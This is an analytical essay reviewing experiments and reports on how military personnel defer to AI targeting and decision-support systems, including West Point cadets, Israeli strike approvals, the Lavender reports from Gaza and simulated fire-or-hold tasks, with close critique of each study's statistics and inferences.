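Only the cadets' response to the label is statistically significant. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's summary tables put the overall share of changed answers at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, about twice the rates given here. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference.

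The small gap between human and AI advisers suggests that much of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to advice in general. In the full nine-country survey, people changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they were more likely to follow the AI than the human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may see even a half-trained algorithm as less prone to error than a half-trained person.

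In that survey, describing the AI as "extensively tested" made people only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers after its advice. The label mattered more to people who had done well in practice. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 per cent for one still in testing, while those with low scores changed them about equally often for both. The cadets also had high practice scores, so they may have paid attention to the label partly because they were good at the task. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have a reason to ask whether the AI is any better at it, while those who are guessing may take any help.

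Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response to the label as a sign of calibration. The response was reasonable, because the label was the only information they had about the AI's reliability, but in this experiment it did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Responding this way would also make cadets easier to mislead if a system had an undeservedly favourable label, perhaps because the armed forces had tested it against different aircraft or in better weather. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias, but a label can help people form them only if it is true for the conditions in which they use the system.

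*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on an AI that tends to tell users what they want to hear. The more explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the AI and how objective they thought it was, but had little effect on their susceptibility to its advice. Tests of labels for military use should therefore measure people's decisions as well as their opinions of the system.

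### Training and other explanations

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education is the most likely reason they followed bad advice less often. West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and responsible use of AI, and made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Cadets also study how to make decisions with serious consequences. The researchers acknowledge they cannot prove that this training caused the difference.

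The experiment didn't test training, since it had no group of untrained cadets and did not measure the same cadets before and after a course. The headline of Defense One's article, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, therefore goes beyond the evidence. In the article, Horowitz said only that the results suggest such training "could be effective".

The training might have worked by increasing the cadets' knowledge of AI. Cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public, and Kahn and colleagues argue that this puts them further along the curve towards good calibration. But on the curve fitted to the nine-country survey, people were most easily swayed at a score of about 0.42. Using that survey's weights, the cadets would average roughly 0.39, close to that peak. The simple averages peak much earlier, at about 0.22,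 which would put the cadets past it. In the model of over-deference, AI background had no detectable effect, although being a cadet did. If training made the difference, it probably worked through something the index does not measure, such as a habit of checking.

The public took the survey in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets took it in 2025, when many people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison on three grounds. They argue that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, so the task was no easier in 2025. They doubt that the average person's understanding of AI has changed much, especially outside the United States. And they consider the cadets' training the most important difference between the groups, and the age of the public survey does not affect that training.

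The first reply is convincing about people's ability to do the task, but it doesn't address their willingness to trust an AI. The second is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background are "undoubtedly" due to greater exposure to AI since 2022. The third assumes what the comparison is supposed to show. The passage of time could also have had the opposite effect, since a little more familiarity with AI might have made the public more deferential. A new survey of the public would be a cheap way to find out.

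Selection may also explain the difference between the cadets and the public. West Point chooses its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The researchers recruited from a compulsory course to avoid testing only cadets with a particular interest. They matched the public to the cadets on age and university attendance, but not on academic ability or nationality. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries, and the model doesn't adjust for country. Comparing the cadets with only the young Americans in the public sample would remove that problem, but there would be only about 78 such Americans if each country contributed equally.

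Greater skill at the task may explain more of the gap between cadets and the public than the paper allows. Cadets scored 77 per cent in practice, while the public scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Many members of the public may have followed wrong advice because they could not do the task, even with the aircraft's features visible, so it is debatable whether they "could have known better".

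The cadets' advantage remains when Kahn and colleagues include practice scores in their model. However, the practice test had only five two-way choices, so it measures skill poorly. If luck works as it does in coin tosses, it accounts for about four fifths of the variation in the nine-country practice scores, so adjusting for these scores removes only a small part of any real difference in ability.

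In the nine-country survey, each extra aircraft identified correctly in practice was associated with 1.1 points less switching after AI advice. Cadets identified 1.25 more aircraft than the matched public, which by a rough calculation would explain only about 1.4 points of the 9-point gap in overall switching. The practice score is a noisy measure of skill, and the standard correction for that noise multiplies the estimate by about five, to roughly 7 points, or most of the gap. The smaller estimate would be more accurate if people responded to the score they saw rather than to their actual skill. The larger one would suggest that practice at identifying aircraft could protect operators at least as well as lessons about AI.

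Expertise does not guarantee better use of a decision-support system, even if it makes people less dependent on one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested AI advice on tutoring decisions. In three of the conditions with AI advice, tutors were wrong despite correct advice more often than online participants were.

Cadets may also have tried harder. They can expect to use such systems in combat, which Kahn and colleagues mention as an incentive to do well. Their course bonus was for finishing the survey, apparently with no extra reward for accuracy. But motivation alone may not be enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong AI advice made people less willing to admit uncertainty even when they had an incentive to be accurate. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that the share of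 "I don't know" answers in that study fell from 44 to 3 per cent with AI advice, and accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent.

Training, the researchers' explanation, remains plausible. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI literacy course helped students better regulate their use of a language model in a science task. Researchers could test the same idea at West Point by randomly assigning cadets to receive AI training before or after the aircraft task. A third group could practise identifying aircraft for the same amount of time. If the AI training worked better than the aircraft practice, that would be good evidence for the training explanation.

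How serving officers behave remains an open question. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers, since surveys of senior officers' attitudes to AI cannot show which advice those officers would follow.

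## Approving strikes recommended by a targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross (2026) ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a decision-support system used in real targeting. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The West Point cadets, by contrast, responded much the same way to advice from an AI as to advice from a person.

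This is hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza, where Israeli officers allegedly approved AI-generated targets in about 20 seconds each. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that legal and ethical scholars often assume, usually without empirical evidence, that people will rubber-stamp an AI's targets. The experiments are a serious attempt to provide that evidence, but they test a narrower question than whether officers catch the AI's mistakes.

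### Expected civilian harm

Researchers asked participants to judge intelligence about a target and attributed that intelligence either to an AI or to human analysts. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, sets out two possibilities: people might defer to the AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worry about the AI's limits and about who answers for its mistakes.

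The preference for human intelligence was strongest when the strike was likely to harm many civilians. Shereshevsky's summary gives the direction of the gap but no approval rates, so it doesn't show how large the gap was.

A wider gap at high civilian harm need not mean that people trust the AI less when more lives are at stake. Suppose an officer approves a strike only if:

chance that the target is genuine × military value of a genuine target > expected civilian harm

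The officer thinks human intelligence is right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. If the expected harm is 30 per cent of the military value, the officer approves the strike whichever source proposed it. If the harm is 85 per cent of the value, the officer approves only the strike based on human intelligence. The officer rates the AI's accuracy the same in both cases, but 80 per cent is too low to justify the more harmful strike.

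Real decisions are less mechanical than this, because the law of war forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage but sets no numerical ratio. Researchers could still test the explanation by asking participants how likely each target is to be genuine. If participants trust the AI equally at both levels of harm, they are probably applying a stricter standard to the deadlier strike.

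Personal traits also predicted approval, according to a reader's summary of the paper's results posted below Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The summary links higher approval to vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and having conservative political views. These are correlations, and none of the traits makes intelligence more accurate. An officer who wants revenge may approve a doubtful strike without trusting the AI, and teaching that officer about the AI's weaknesses would then change little.

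### Aversion and over-deference together

Measuring over-deference requires some recommendations that participants could have recognised as wrong. Neither the paper's abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions any. Both report how willing people were to approve strikes recommended by each source.

If no recommendation was known to be wrong, the lower approval rate for AI recommendations shows that participants preferred human sources, but it can't rule out over-deference to the AI. Suppose officers approve 90 per cent of the wrong strikes proposed by human analysts and 80 per cent of those proposed by an AI. An experiment that compared the two sources would show algorithm aversion, even though officers would still approve most of the AI's wrong strikes. The difference might even reflect too much trust in the human analysts.

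The same objection applies to claims that participants relied too little on the AI. Participants who rejected strikes the AI recommended may have been ignoring good intelligence, or they may have been right to do so.

Experimenters could add some kinds of known mistake more easily than others. A strike can be wrong because the target is not a militant, or because it would harm too many civilians for what it achieves. To test the first kind, an experimenter can write a file in which the named man is clearly somebody else and count how many officers notice. The second kind is harder to test because experienced military lawyers may disagree about whether 15 expected civilian deaths are excessive, which leaves the experimenter with no agreed answer to score against.

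Even with these limits, the experiments count against the simplest version of the automation-bias argument, in which people approve a strike more readily because a computer proposed it. The participants came from a military that uses such systems, and they outnumbered the West Point cadets by more than eight to one. However, the abstract describes them only as "military personnel", so some or all of them may never have approved a strike.

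### More detail about the source

In the second experiment, participants saw more of the information behind each recommendation, and the gap between their responses to AI and human intelligence disappeared. Each scenario included three points of source data, according to the summary on Schneier's page. Shandler and colleagues conclude that such "explainable AI" features reduce algorithm aversion and promote "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations.

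One plausible explanation is that people distrust the AI partly because they can't see its reasons, and that once they can, they judge the reasons and care less about who or what supplied them. But the gap may have closed either because the detail made people more willing to approve the AI's strikes or because it made them less willing to approve the human analysts' strikes.

The evidence for the effect of detail may also be weaker than the evidence for the original gap. If everyone in the second experiment saw the extra information, it was not randomly assigned, and the comparison is between two separate experiments whose participants may have differed in other ways. Showing that a gap has disappeared is also difficult. If the 2,015 people were split evenly between the experiments and between the two sources, and each judged one strike, each experiment would have had an 80 per cent chance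 of detecting a gap of about 9 percentage points and could easily have missed a smaller one. For the same chance of detecting a change in the gap between experiments, the change would have had to be 12 or 13 points. Having each person judge several strikes would have improved these chances.

Suppose the detail did make people approve more of the AI's strikes. That would be an improvement only if they became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The invented figures below describe 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong.

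| | No detail | Detail that only persuades | Detail that helps people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved | 54 of 90 | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Overall approval rate | 60% | 80% | 82% |

Both kinds of detail raise approval by about 20 points, so they would be hard to tell apart in an experiment that recorded only approval. But one kind leads to two more wrong strikes, while the other prevents five.

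A detailed case against a target can be persuasive but uninformative if all the details come from the same source. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) relays two kinds of mistake attributed to Lavender, the Israeli system that rates how likely a person is to be a militant. It confused people with militants of the same name, and it flagged people who had inherited a militant's phone number. Suppose an officer sees that a man's phone has called known militants, visited their meeting place and belonged to their group chat. All three records may be accurate but describe someone who used the phone before him.

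The officer could become far too confident by counting these as three separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the man starts with a 20 per cent chance of being a militant, or odds of 1 to 4, and each fact is twice as likely to be true of a militant as of a civilian. Three independent facts would multiply the odds by eight, to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If all three reflect one phone's history, they are worth little more than a single fact, which would raise the chance to 33 per cent. A more useful explanation would include the facts' shared source and the last time someone confirmed who had the phone.

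### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The 20-second figure comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972, a magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. As Longreads (2024) quotes it, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

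The number is one anonymous person's estimate of their own habit, not a measured average. The investigation drew on six intelligence sources, and *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) reports that four of them said Lavender had marked 37,000 Palestinian men as potential targets. The reported error rate was 10 per cent. The International Cinephile Society's *Venice 2026 review* (2026) reports that an officer in *NAZA*, Abraham and Rachel Szor's September 2026 documentary, put it at about 15 per cent. At those rates, between 3,700 and 5,550 of the men would have been wrongly marked, although being marked did not always lead to a strike.

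Checking that the target is male would catch very few of these errors, because a man who shares a militant's name or has inherited a militant's phone would still pass. If the account is accurate, the check provided only nominal oversight of the target's identity, however sceptical the officer was.

The army disputes the account. In 2024 it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan said that such tools are used very early in the process, and that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers later review the targets and sometimes send them back. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, points out that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. He thinks the two accounts are compatible, because the army describes how the process is meant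 to work and the sources describe what happened under pressure.

Elliott doubted that perhaps ten lawyers on duty could properly review 36 targets an hour. Cox, a former military lawyer who has taken part in thousands of target reviews, strongly objected in a comment below Elliott's article. He said that legal review of every target is good practice but not always possible in a large war, and that its absence does not show a permissive attitude to killing civilians. He also criticised Elliott for relying on reports from unnamed sources. These are fair points about the lawyers and the evidence, but they do not address how carefully anyone checked who the targets were.

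After the documentary's premiere, a military official gave a fuller account of the targeting process. i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) lists seven stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence analysis | Analysts gather and compare sources |
| 2. Verification | A separate intelligence officer checks the material and decides whether to designate a target |
| 3. Planning | Operational staff choose the weapon, timing and intended effect |
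| 4. Legal review | Military lawyers assess the plan, set conditions or send it back |
| 5. Command decision | Commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage |
| 6. Real-time assessment | New surveillance or intelligence can change or cancel the strike |
| 7. Review after the strike | A separate unit assesses the outcome |

The official said that everyone interviewed in the film had worked in the first stage and could not see the later ones. If so, the 20 seconds may cover only a first look. But the film-makers, who interviewed 24 soldiers for +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), most of them intelligence officers, say that some repeatedly approved bombings, which is work well beyond the first stage. The official had not seen the whole film and was relying partly on viewers' accounts and press coverage.

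The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (2026) notes that a source in Abraham's original report said a strike remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage" after a person had checked the target. So even by Abraham's account, the 20 seconds did not cover the whole process. But estimating how many civilians are in a house does not test whether the targeted man is a militant.

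This also matters for the seven stages, because most of them examine something other than identity. Suppose each check from stage two to stage six catches half of the mistakes it is meant to catch. About 3 per cent of mistaken identifications would survive if all five checks tested for them, but 25 per cent would survive if only the verifying officer and the final assessment did. Records of how long each stage took and how many targets it rejected would do more to settle the dispute than further testimony from either side.

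### How sceptical officers could approve quickly

The experiments and the reports from Gaza could both be accurate, because a participant in an experiment can reject a strike without disobeying anyone or delaying military operations, while an officer may not be able to.

Commanders can make most of the decision before the officer sees a target. If they have already approved the use of a list, an officer who doubts the software may still follow the list under orders. Commanders also decide how certain the system must be. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* explains that a high threshold reduces the risk of killing misidentified civilians, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, even with good software.

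Suppose that 20,000 people score above 90 per cent on a system like Lavender and that 5 per cent of them are civilians. Commanders then lower the threshold to 70 per cent, which adds 17,000 people, a quarter of them civilians. The list now contains 5,250 civilians instead of 1,000, although the software is the same and the officers checking the list trust it no more than before. Elliott relays an allegation that the Israeli signals intelligence unit widened Lavender's criteria during the first weeks of the war.

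Political leaders can add to the pressure by demanding more targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a strongly critical commentary, recounts an exchange about 48 hours into the war, which the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth later published. Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By day 35 the army said it had attacked 15,000, an average of nearly 430 a day and more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014.

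At that pace, careful review looks like an obstacle, since spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 people would take more than 6,000 hours. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert argues that under operational pressure, human judgement is increasingly treated as a bottleneck to remove, and warns that AI-enabled workflows determine which options reach a commander. An officer with a minute to review a strike can reject the building the software recommends, but has little chance of finding a better option that it left out.

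Israeli army officials told The Jerusalem Post that more errors can happen in rushed operations, such as the June 2024 rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani, when a rescue vehicle got stuck and the air force had minutes to protect it (*IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, 2026). They also said that officers kept considerable discretion even then. That emergency differs from approving strikes on a steady flow of suspected militants in their homes, where the hurry may come mostly from the number of targets.

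Scepticism also does little to help officers who can't tell which targets are wrong. Rejecting every target would stop the campaign, so officers under orders to keep it going will probably approve them all despite their doubts.

Some decision-makers may not have known they were relying on AI. The Washington Post, in a story carried by the NZ Herald, reported that intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether human analysts or AI had produced the information. Shandler and colleagues, by contrast, told their participants where the intelligence came from. A commander who distrusts AI as much as those participants did would treat an unlabelled report like any other, so that distrust may affect decisions only if reports are labelled with their source.

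Finally, a chain of reviewers can make each one less careful. An analyst may let a doubtful target through because a lawyer and a commander will see it later, while the commander assumes the analyst has confirmed the target's identity. The experiments tested individual judgements, so they don't show how people behave when they expect someone else to catch mistakes. A good next test would run the replica with a long queue, orders to meet a quota, a second reviewer and some targets that the researchers know are wrong.

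### The 2026 war against Iran

AI helped US forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by Georgia Tech (2026). The forces used Claude with the Maven system to help find and rank targets.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent approving each one, because many people can review targets at once and much of the work can happen before a war. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying The Economist, reports that Israel came to the joint preparations with a bank of thousands of Iranian targets, each already matched to a weapon. Planners could have spent days on a target that aircraft hit in the first hour. The information on a prepared target may be out of date by the time of the strike, so the officer who approves it needs to check what has changed since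 the original review.

A European general with direct knowledge of both countries' operations said that Israel gave its decision-support systems more autonomy to generate targets than he would ever have received himself. A person can still approve every strike when a system has this autonomy, and that person's check becomes more important.

At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A deadly strike on a school in Iran had already raised questions about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. A bad AI recommendation, old intelligence or a human mistake could lead to such a strike. To determine the cause, investigators would need to know what the approving officer saw and for how long. The pace of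 the war is a reason to worry about rushed approval, but it does not measure whether officers defer too much to AI.

### More targets and less restraint

Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a more profound risk than automation bias. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue in an article that AI could greatly increase destruction even if every target were lawful and officers reviewed each one in good faith.

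Their argument starts with the law of war, which permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and attack them all. AI makes targets easier to find. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year.

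More accurate strikes would not necessarily compensate for this, because the total harm depends on how many there are:

total civilian harm = number of strikes × average civilian harm per strike

If an armed force attacked every target in the illustration, the harm per strike would have to fall by more than 99 per cent to keep total harm the same. Even if sceptical officers approved 80 per cent of the human analysts' targets and only 60 per cent of the AI's, approved strikes would rise from 80 to 10,950. In practice, shortages of aircraft and bombs would stop an armed force well before it reached that number, so the illustration shows how the limit on strikes shifts rather than how many people would die.

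Ben Daniel argues that the killing could not have reached the same scale without AI targeting tools. The comparison with 2014 can't establish this, since the two wars also had very different causes and aims. The exchange between Netanyahu and Halevi gives the argument some support, because a shortage of approved targets came up as a reason for not striking more. But Netanyahu reportedly replied that he did not care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have caused enormous destruction without AI, by bombing whole areas or lowering its standards for human analysts.

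Shereshevsky accepts that his argument is theoretical, and that nobody knows whether states in such bitter conflicts would carry out far fewer strikes without decision-support systems. He and Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for AI-assisted strikes, such as presuming a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit, or allowing these strikes only against high-value targets.

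A fixed limit would be easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful, because a tired officer can check a number in a few seconds. But it would depend on honest estimates of civilian harm, and commanders could come to treat anything below the limit as approved. The Israeli dispute already includes a version of this problem. Sources said the army set numbers of civilian deaths it would accept for junior and senior militants, while the military official said the sources had probably confused permission to kill that many people with the point at which a more senior commander must decide. Shereshevsky also warns that states would argue over who counts as high-value, and that the defending side might place more of its forces among civilians to use the rule as protection.

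## Cadets deciding whether to fire in simulated engagements

The Israeli personnel judged intelligence about targets they could not observe themselves. A gunner watching a stranger walk towards friendly troops can look for a weapon and compare what he sees with the software's label. An Australian team put trainee officers in this position and found that AI labels had no detectable effect on whether they fired. Advice did change people's answers in studies by Belgian and US researchers, who gave cadets decisions that closer observation could not settle because lives were at risk whatever the cadet chose.

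### Labels on a gunner's screen

The 81 trainee officers in the Australian experiment came from all three services, and most were in their third year at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission from 500 metres away. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy. The gunner could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

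Each cadet watched 12 filmed encounters of about 20 seconds and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. In half of them, someone in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a man or a woman with a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The right decision was to shoot anyone who produced a rifle or gun and to hold fire on everyone else. Some clips had text labels, either correct or incorrect, that imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial system that identifies objects in a video feed.

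In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed the first 54 cadets clear footage. When the labels had no effect, the researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets.

| Right decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 79% | 69% |
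| Incorrect label | 76% | 72% |
| No label | 78% | 67% |

The full report gives these percentages for the rifle-and-camera clips, but they average to its totals for all clips, so they almost certainly cover both kinds of clip. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

The gap between the first two rows gives a rough rate of deference. Suppose cadets would be right in a share *a* of clips on their own, and give way to the label in a share *r* of the cases where it contradicts them:

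right decisions with correct labels = a + (1 − a) × r

right decisions with incorrect labels = a × (1 − r)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *r*, the rate at which cadets deferred. The estimate is about 3 per cent for cadets who saw clear footage (95 per cent confidence interval roughly −5 to 11) and −3 per cent for those who saw blurred footage (−15 to 9). A negative rate is impossible, so the second estimate presumably reflects chance. These results rule out a rate of 50 per cent, but not the roughly 8 per cent at which West Point cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft.

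The researchers' own statistical model shows how much uncertainty remains for each kind of clip. It measures effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right decision. For the rifle-and-camera clips in clear footage, the two label coefficients each have a standard error of 0.21. If cadets saw each type of label about equally often, the standard error of the gap between correct and incorrect labels is about 0.36, and the gap itself is 0.14:

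95% interval = 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.36, or about −0.57 to 0.85

The first row below converts this back from logarithms, and the other rows use the same method. A ratio above 1 means cadets did better with correct labels.

| Clips | Odds of a right decision with correct labels, relative to incorrect ones | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle or camera, clear | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| Rifle or camera, blurred | 0.8 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
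| Gun or phone, clear | 2.1 | 0.5 to 7.8 |
| Gun or phone, blurred | 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.0 |

These ranges are wide. In the model for clear footage, only 32 per cent of cadets correctly held fire on a person in military clothing with a camera when the label was wrong. When the label was correct, the true figure could be anywhere from 21 to 53 per cent. A system that stopped 20 in every 100 cadets from shooting someone with a camera would be well worth having, and this experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

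Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical concern about such systems is unwarranted, or at least premature. Their results count against wholesale deference in this setting. But an army would have a serious problem if it fired on the wrong person in even 5 per cent of the cases where its software was mistaken.

### Why the cadets ignored the labels

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. They had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them entirely. People also tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information, especially from an unfamiliar machine.

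The cadets also had good reason to distrust the labels. About half of the labels that appeared were wrong, which made them useless for choosing between two possible objects. If each cadet saw four correct and four incorrect labels in random order, 93 per cent of them would have seen a wrong one within the first three. Many participants reported that they stopped trusting the AI once they noticed a mistake.

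Cadets could not always rely on their own eyes, and they often shot the person holding the camera, which had an unusual shape. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the cadets as hesitant to fire, reporting that with clear footage, 96 per cent of decisions were right when the cadet should have held fire, compared with 69 per cent when the cadet should have shot. This conflicts with their model, in which cadets facing an incorrectly labelled person in military clothing were right 94 per cent of the time if the person held a rifle and 32 per cent if the person held a camera.

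The numbers are consistent if 96 per cent of the cadets' decisions to hold fire and 69 per cent of their decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, the cadets fired in about 440 of 648 clips, and about 137 of those shots were at unarmed people. They held fire on only about eight armed people. So they were too ready to shoot, and better labels could have helped if the cadets had been willing to use them.

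Cadets were also overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, and notably more confident with blurred footage than with clear. People who are already sure have little reason to look at a label. Blurring did change how cadets thought the labels affected them. With clear footage, cadets said in 29 per cent of answers that correct labels had a positive effect, and in 34 per cent that incorrect labels had a negative effect. With blurred footage, these figures rose to 38 and 45 per cent, although the decisions themselves show no clear effect.

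Some participants found the clips too slow to create urgency. A real gunner may watch a checkpoint for hours, and by the end of a shift could be more willing to rely on the software to monitor it.

### Drone operators beside an aggressive or cautious AI

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) at Belgium's Royal Military Academy developed a task in which all the evidence stays on the screen but doesn't determine whether to attack. Cadets saw a radar-like grid of 2,500 cells, with 100 pale cells each representing ten allies and sometimes a white cell representing an enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy but could also kill nearby allies.

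In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the team then tested whether the character of the AI's advice mattered. Cadets playing drone operators decided whether to attack with no AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. One of the three kinds of trial posed a moral conflict, with enemies present and a risk of collateral damage. The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in those trials.

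This shows influence but not necessarily over-deference, because reasonable officers could disagree about whether to attack in those trials. The influence still matters for oversight because if a supplier made targeting software more aggressive, officers might accept more collateral damage under the same rules of engagement, and a check for factual errors would not reveal the change.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up study with 36 cadets and officers. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in some blocks of trials and four in others, with and without AI advice.

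| Type of trial | Situation | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Enemies present, no risk to civilians or infrastructure | 96% |
| No attack | No enemies, or civilian risk greater than the military benefit | 2% |
| Moral | Enemies present, high risk to civilians or infrastructure, possible harm to allies if left alone | 60% |

The participants clearly understood the task, since they almost always made the right choice in the two easy types of trial. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI or the time limit on how often participants attacked.

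However, an average attack rate can hide a lot of deference. Suppose the AI recommends attacking in half the moral trials and holding fire in the other half. If the advice raises the attack rate to 75 per cent in the first half and lowers it to 45 per cent in the second, the average is still 60 per cent. To show this, the researchers would need to report attack rates separately for each recommendation.

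*Split-Second Decisions*, a later experiment with cadets and officers, tested over-deference more directly by making some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong. AI assistance made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations. A tighter time limit did not strengthen this effect, although the researchers had expected it to. But in an earlier experiment that Salatino and colleagues cite, people assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's mistakes when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

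The result for obviously wrong advice suggests that neither military training nor visible contrary evidence is enough to prevent over-deference.

### Whether people felt responsible

After each decision in the time-limit experiment, participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

| Condition | Average responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75 |
| With AI | 69 |
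| 15 seconds to decide | 73 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 71 |

Both differences are statistically significant but small. Six points is 3 per cent of the scale's range, and people helped by an AI still felt largely responsible. In the moral trials, the shorter time limit lowered the average from 74 to 70. Participants in the earlier experiment also gave lower ratings of responsibility when they had an AI, whether it was aggressive or conservative.

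Researchers worry about this lower sense of responsibility because an officer who can share the blame with a machine may feel less guilt if a strike goes wrong, and so take less care to prevent it. Some call this moral buffering. But a lower responsibility rating doesn't show that anyone took less care. Someone who acted on advice did share the decision, and may be right to feel slightly less responsible.

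The attack data from Salatino and colleagues do not show that time pressure can lead to over-reliance, though the researchers treat the drop under time pressure as support for that idea. *Split-Second Decisions* found that people felt less responsible with the AI, especially under time pressure, but found no extra over-reliance. People in that experiment also seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI's advice was wrong, so they may have noticed some of the mistakes.

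People usually perceive the delay between an action and its result as shorter when they acted intentionally, so researchers use estimates of that delay as an indirect measure of a person's sense of control. In the experiment with aggressive and conservative AIs, sense of control by this measure was higher in the morally difficult trials, while participants reported feeling less responsible when an AI was present. Neither measure can replace a count of the wrong recommendations people accept.

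### A robot adviser after three months

Most such experiments introduce people to an AI only minutes before it advises them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) instead had 62 US military cadets, with an average age of 19, work with an adviser for three months as part of a course on military strategy. The adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The researchers randomly assigned 21 cadets to a human adviser and 41 to a robot with a humanlike head.

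At the end, the cadets faced a wartime dilemma in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Saving all the civilians would result in about six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers about four million. After a first answer, each cadet received written advice to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. The cadet answered again, then received the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and gave a final answer.

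| | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changed after the first recommendation | 20 of 41 (49%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
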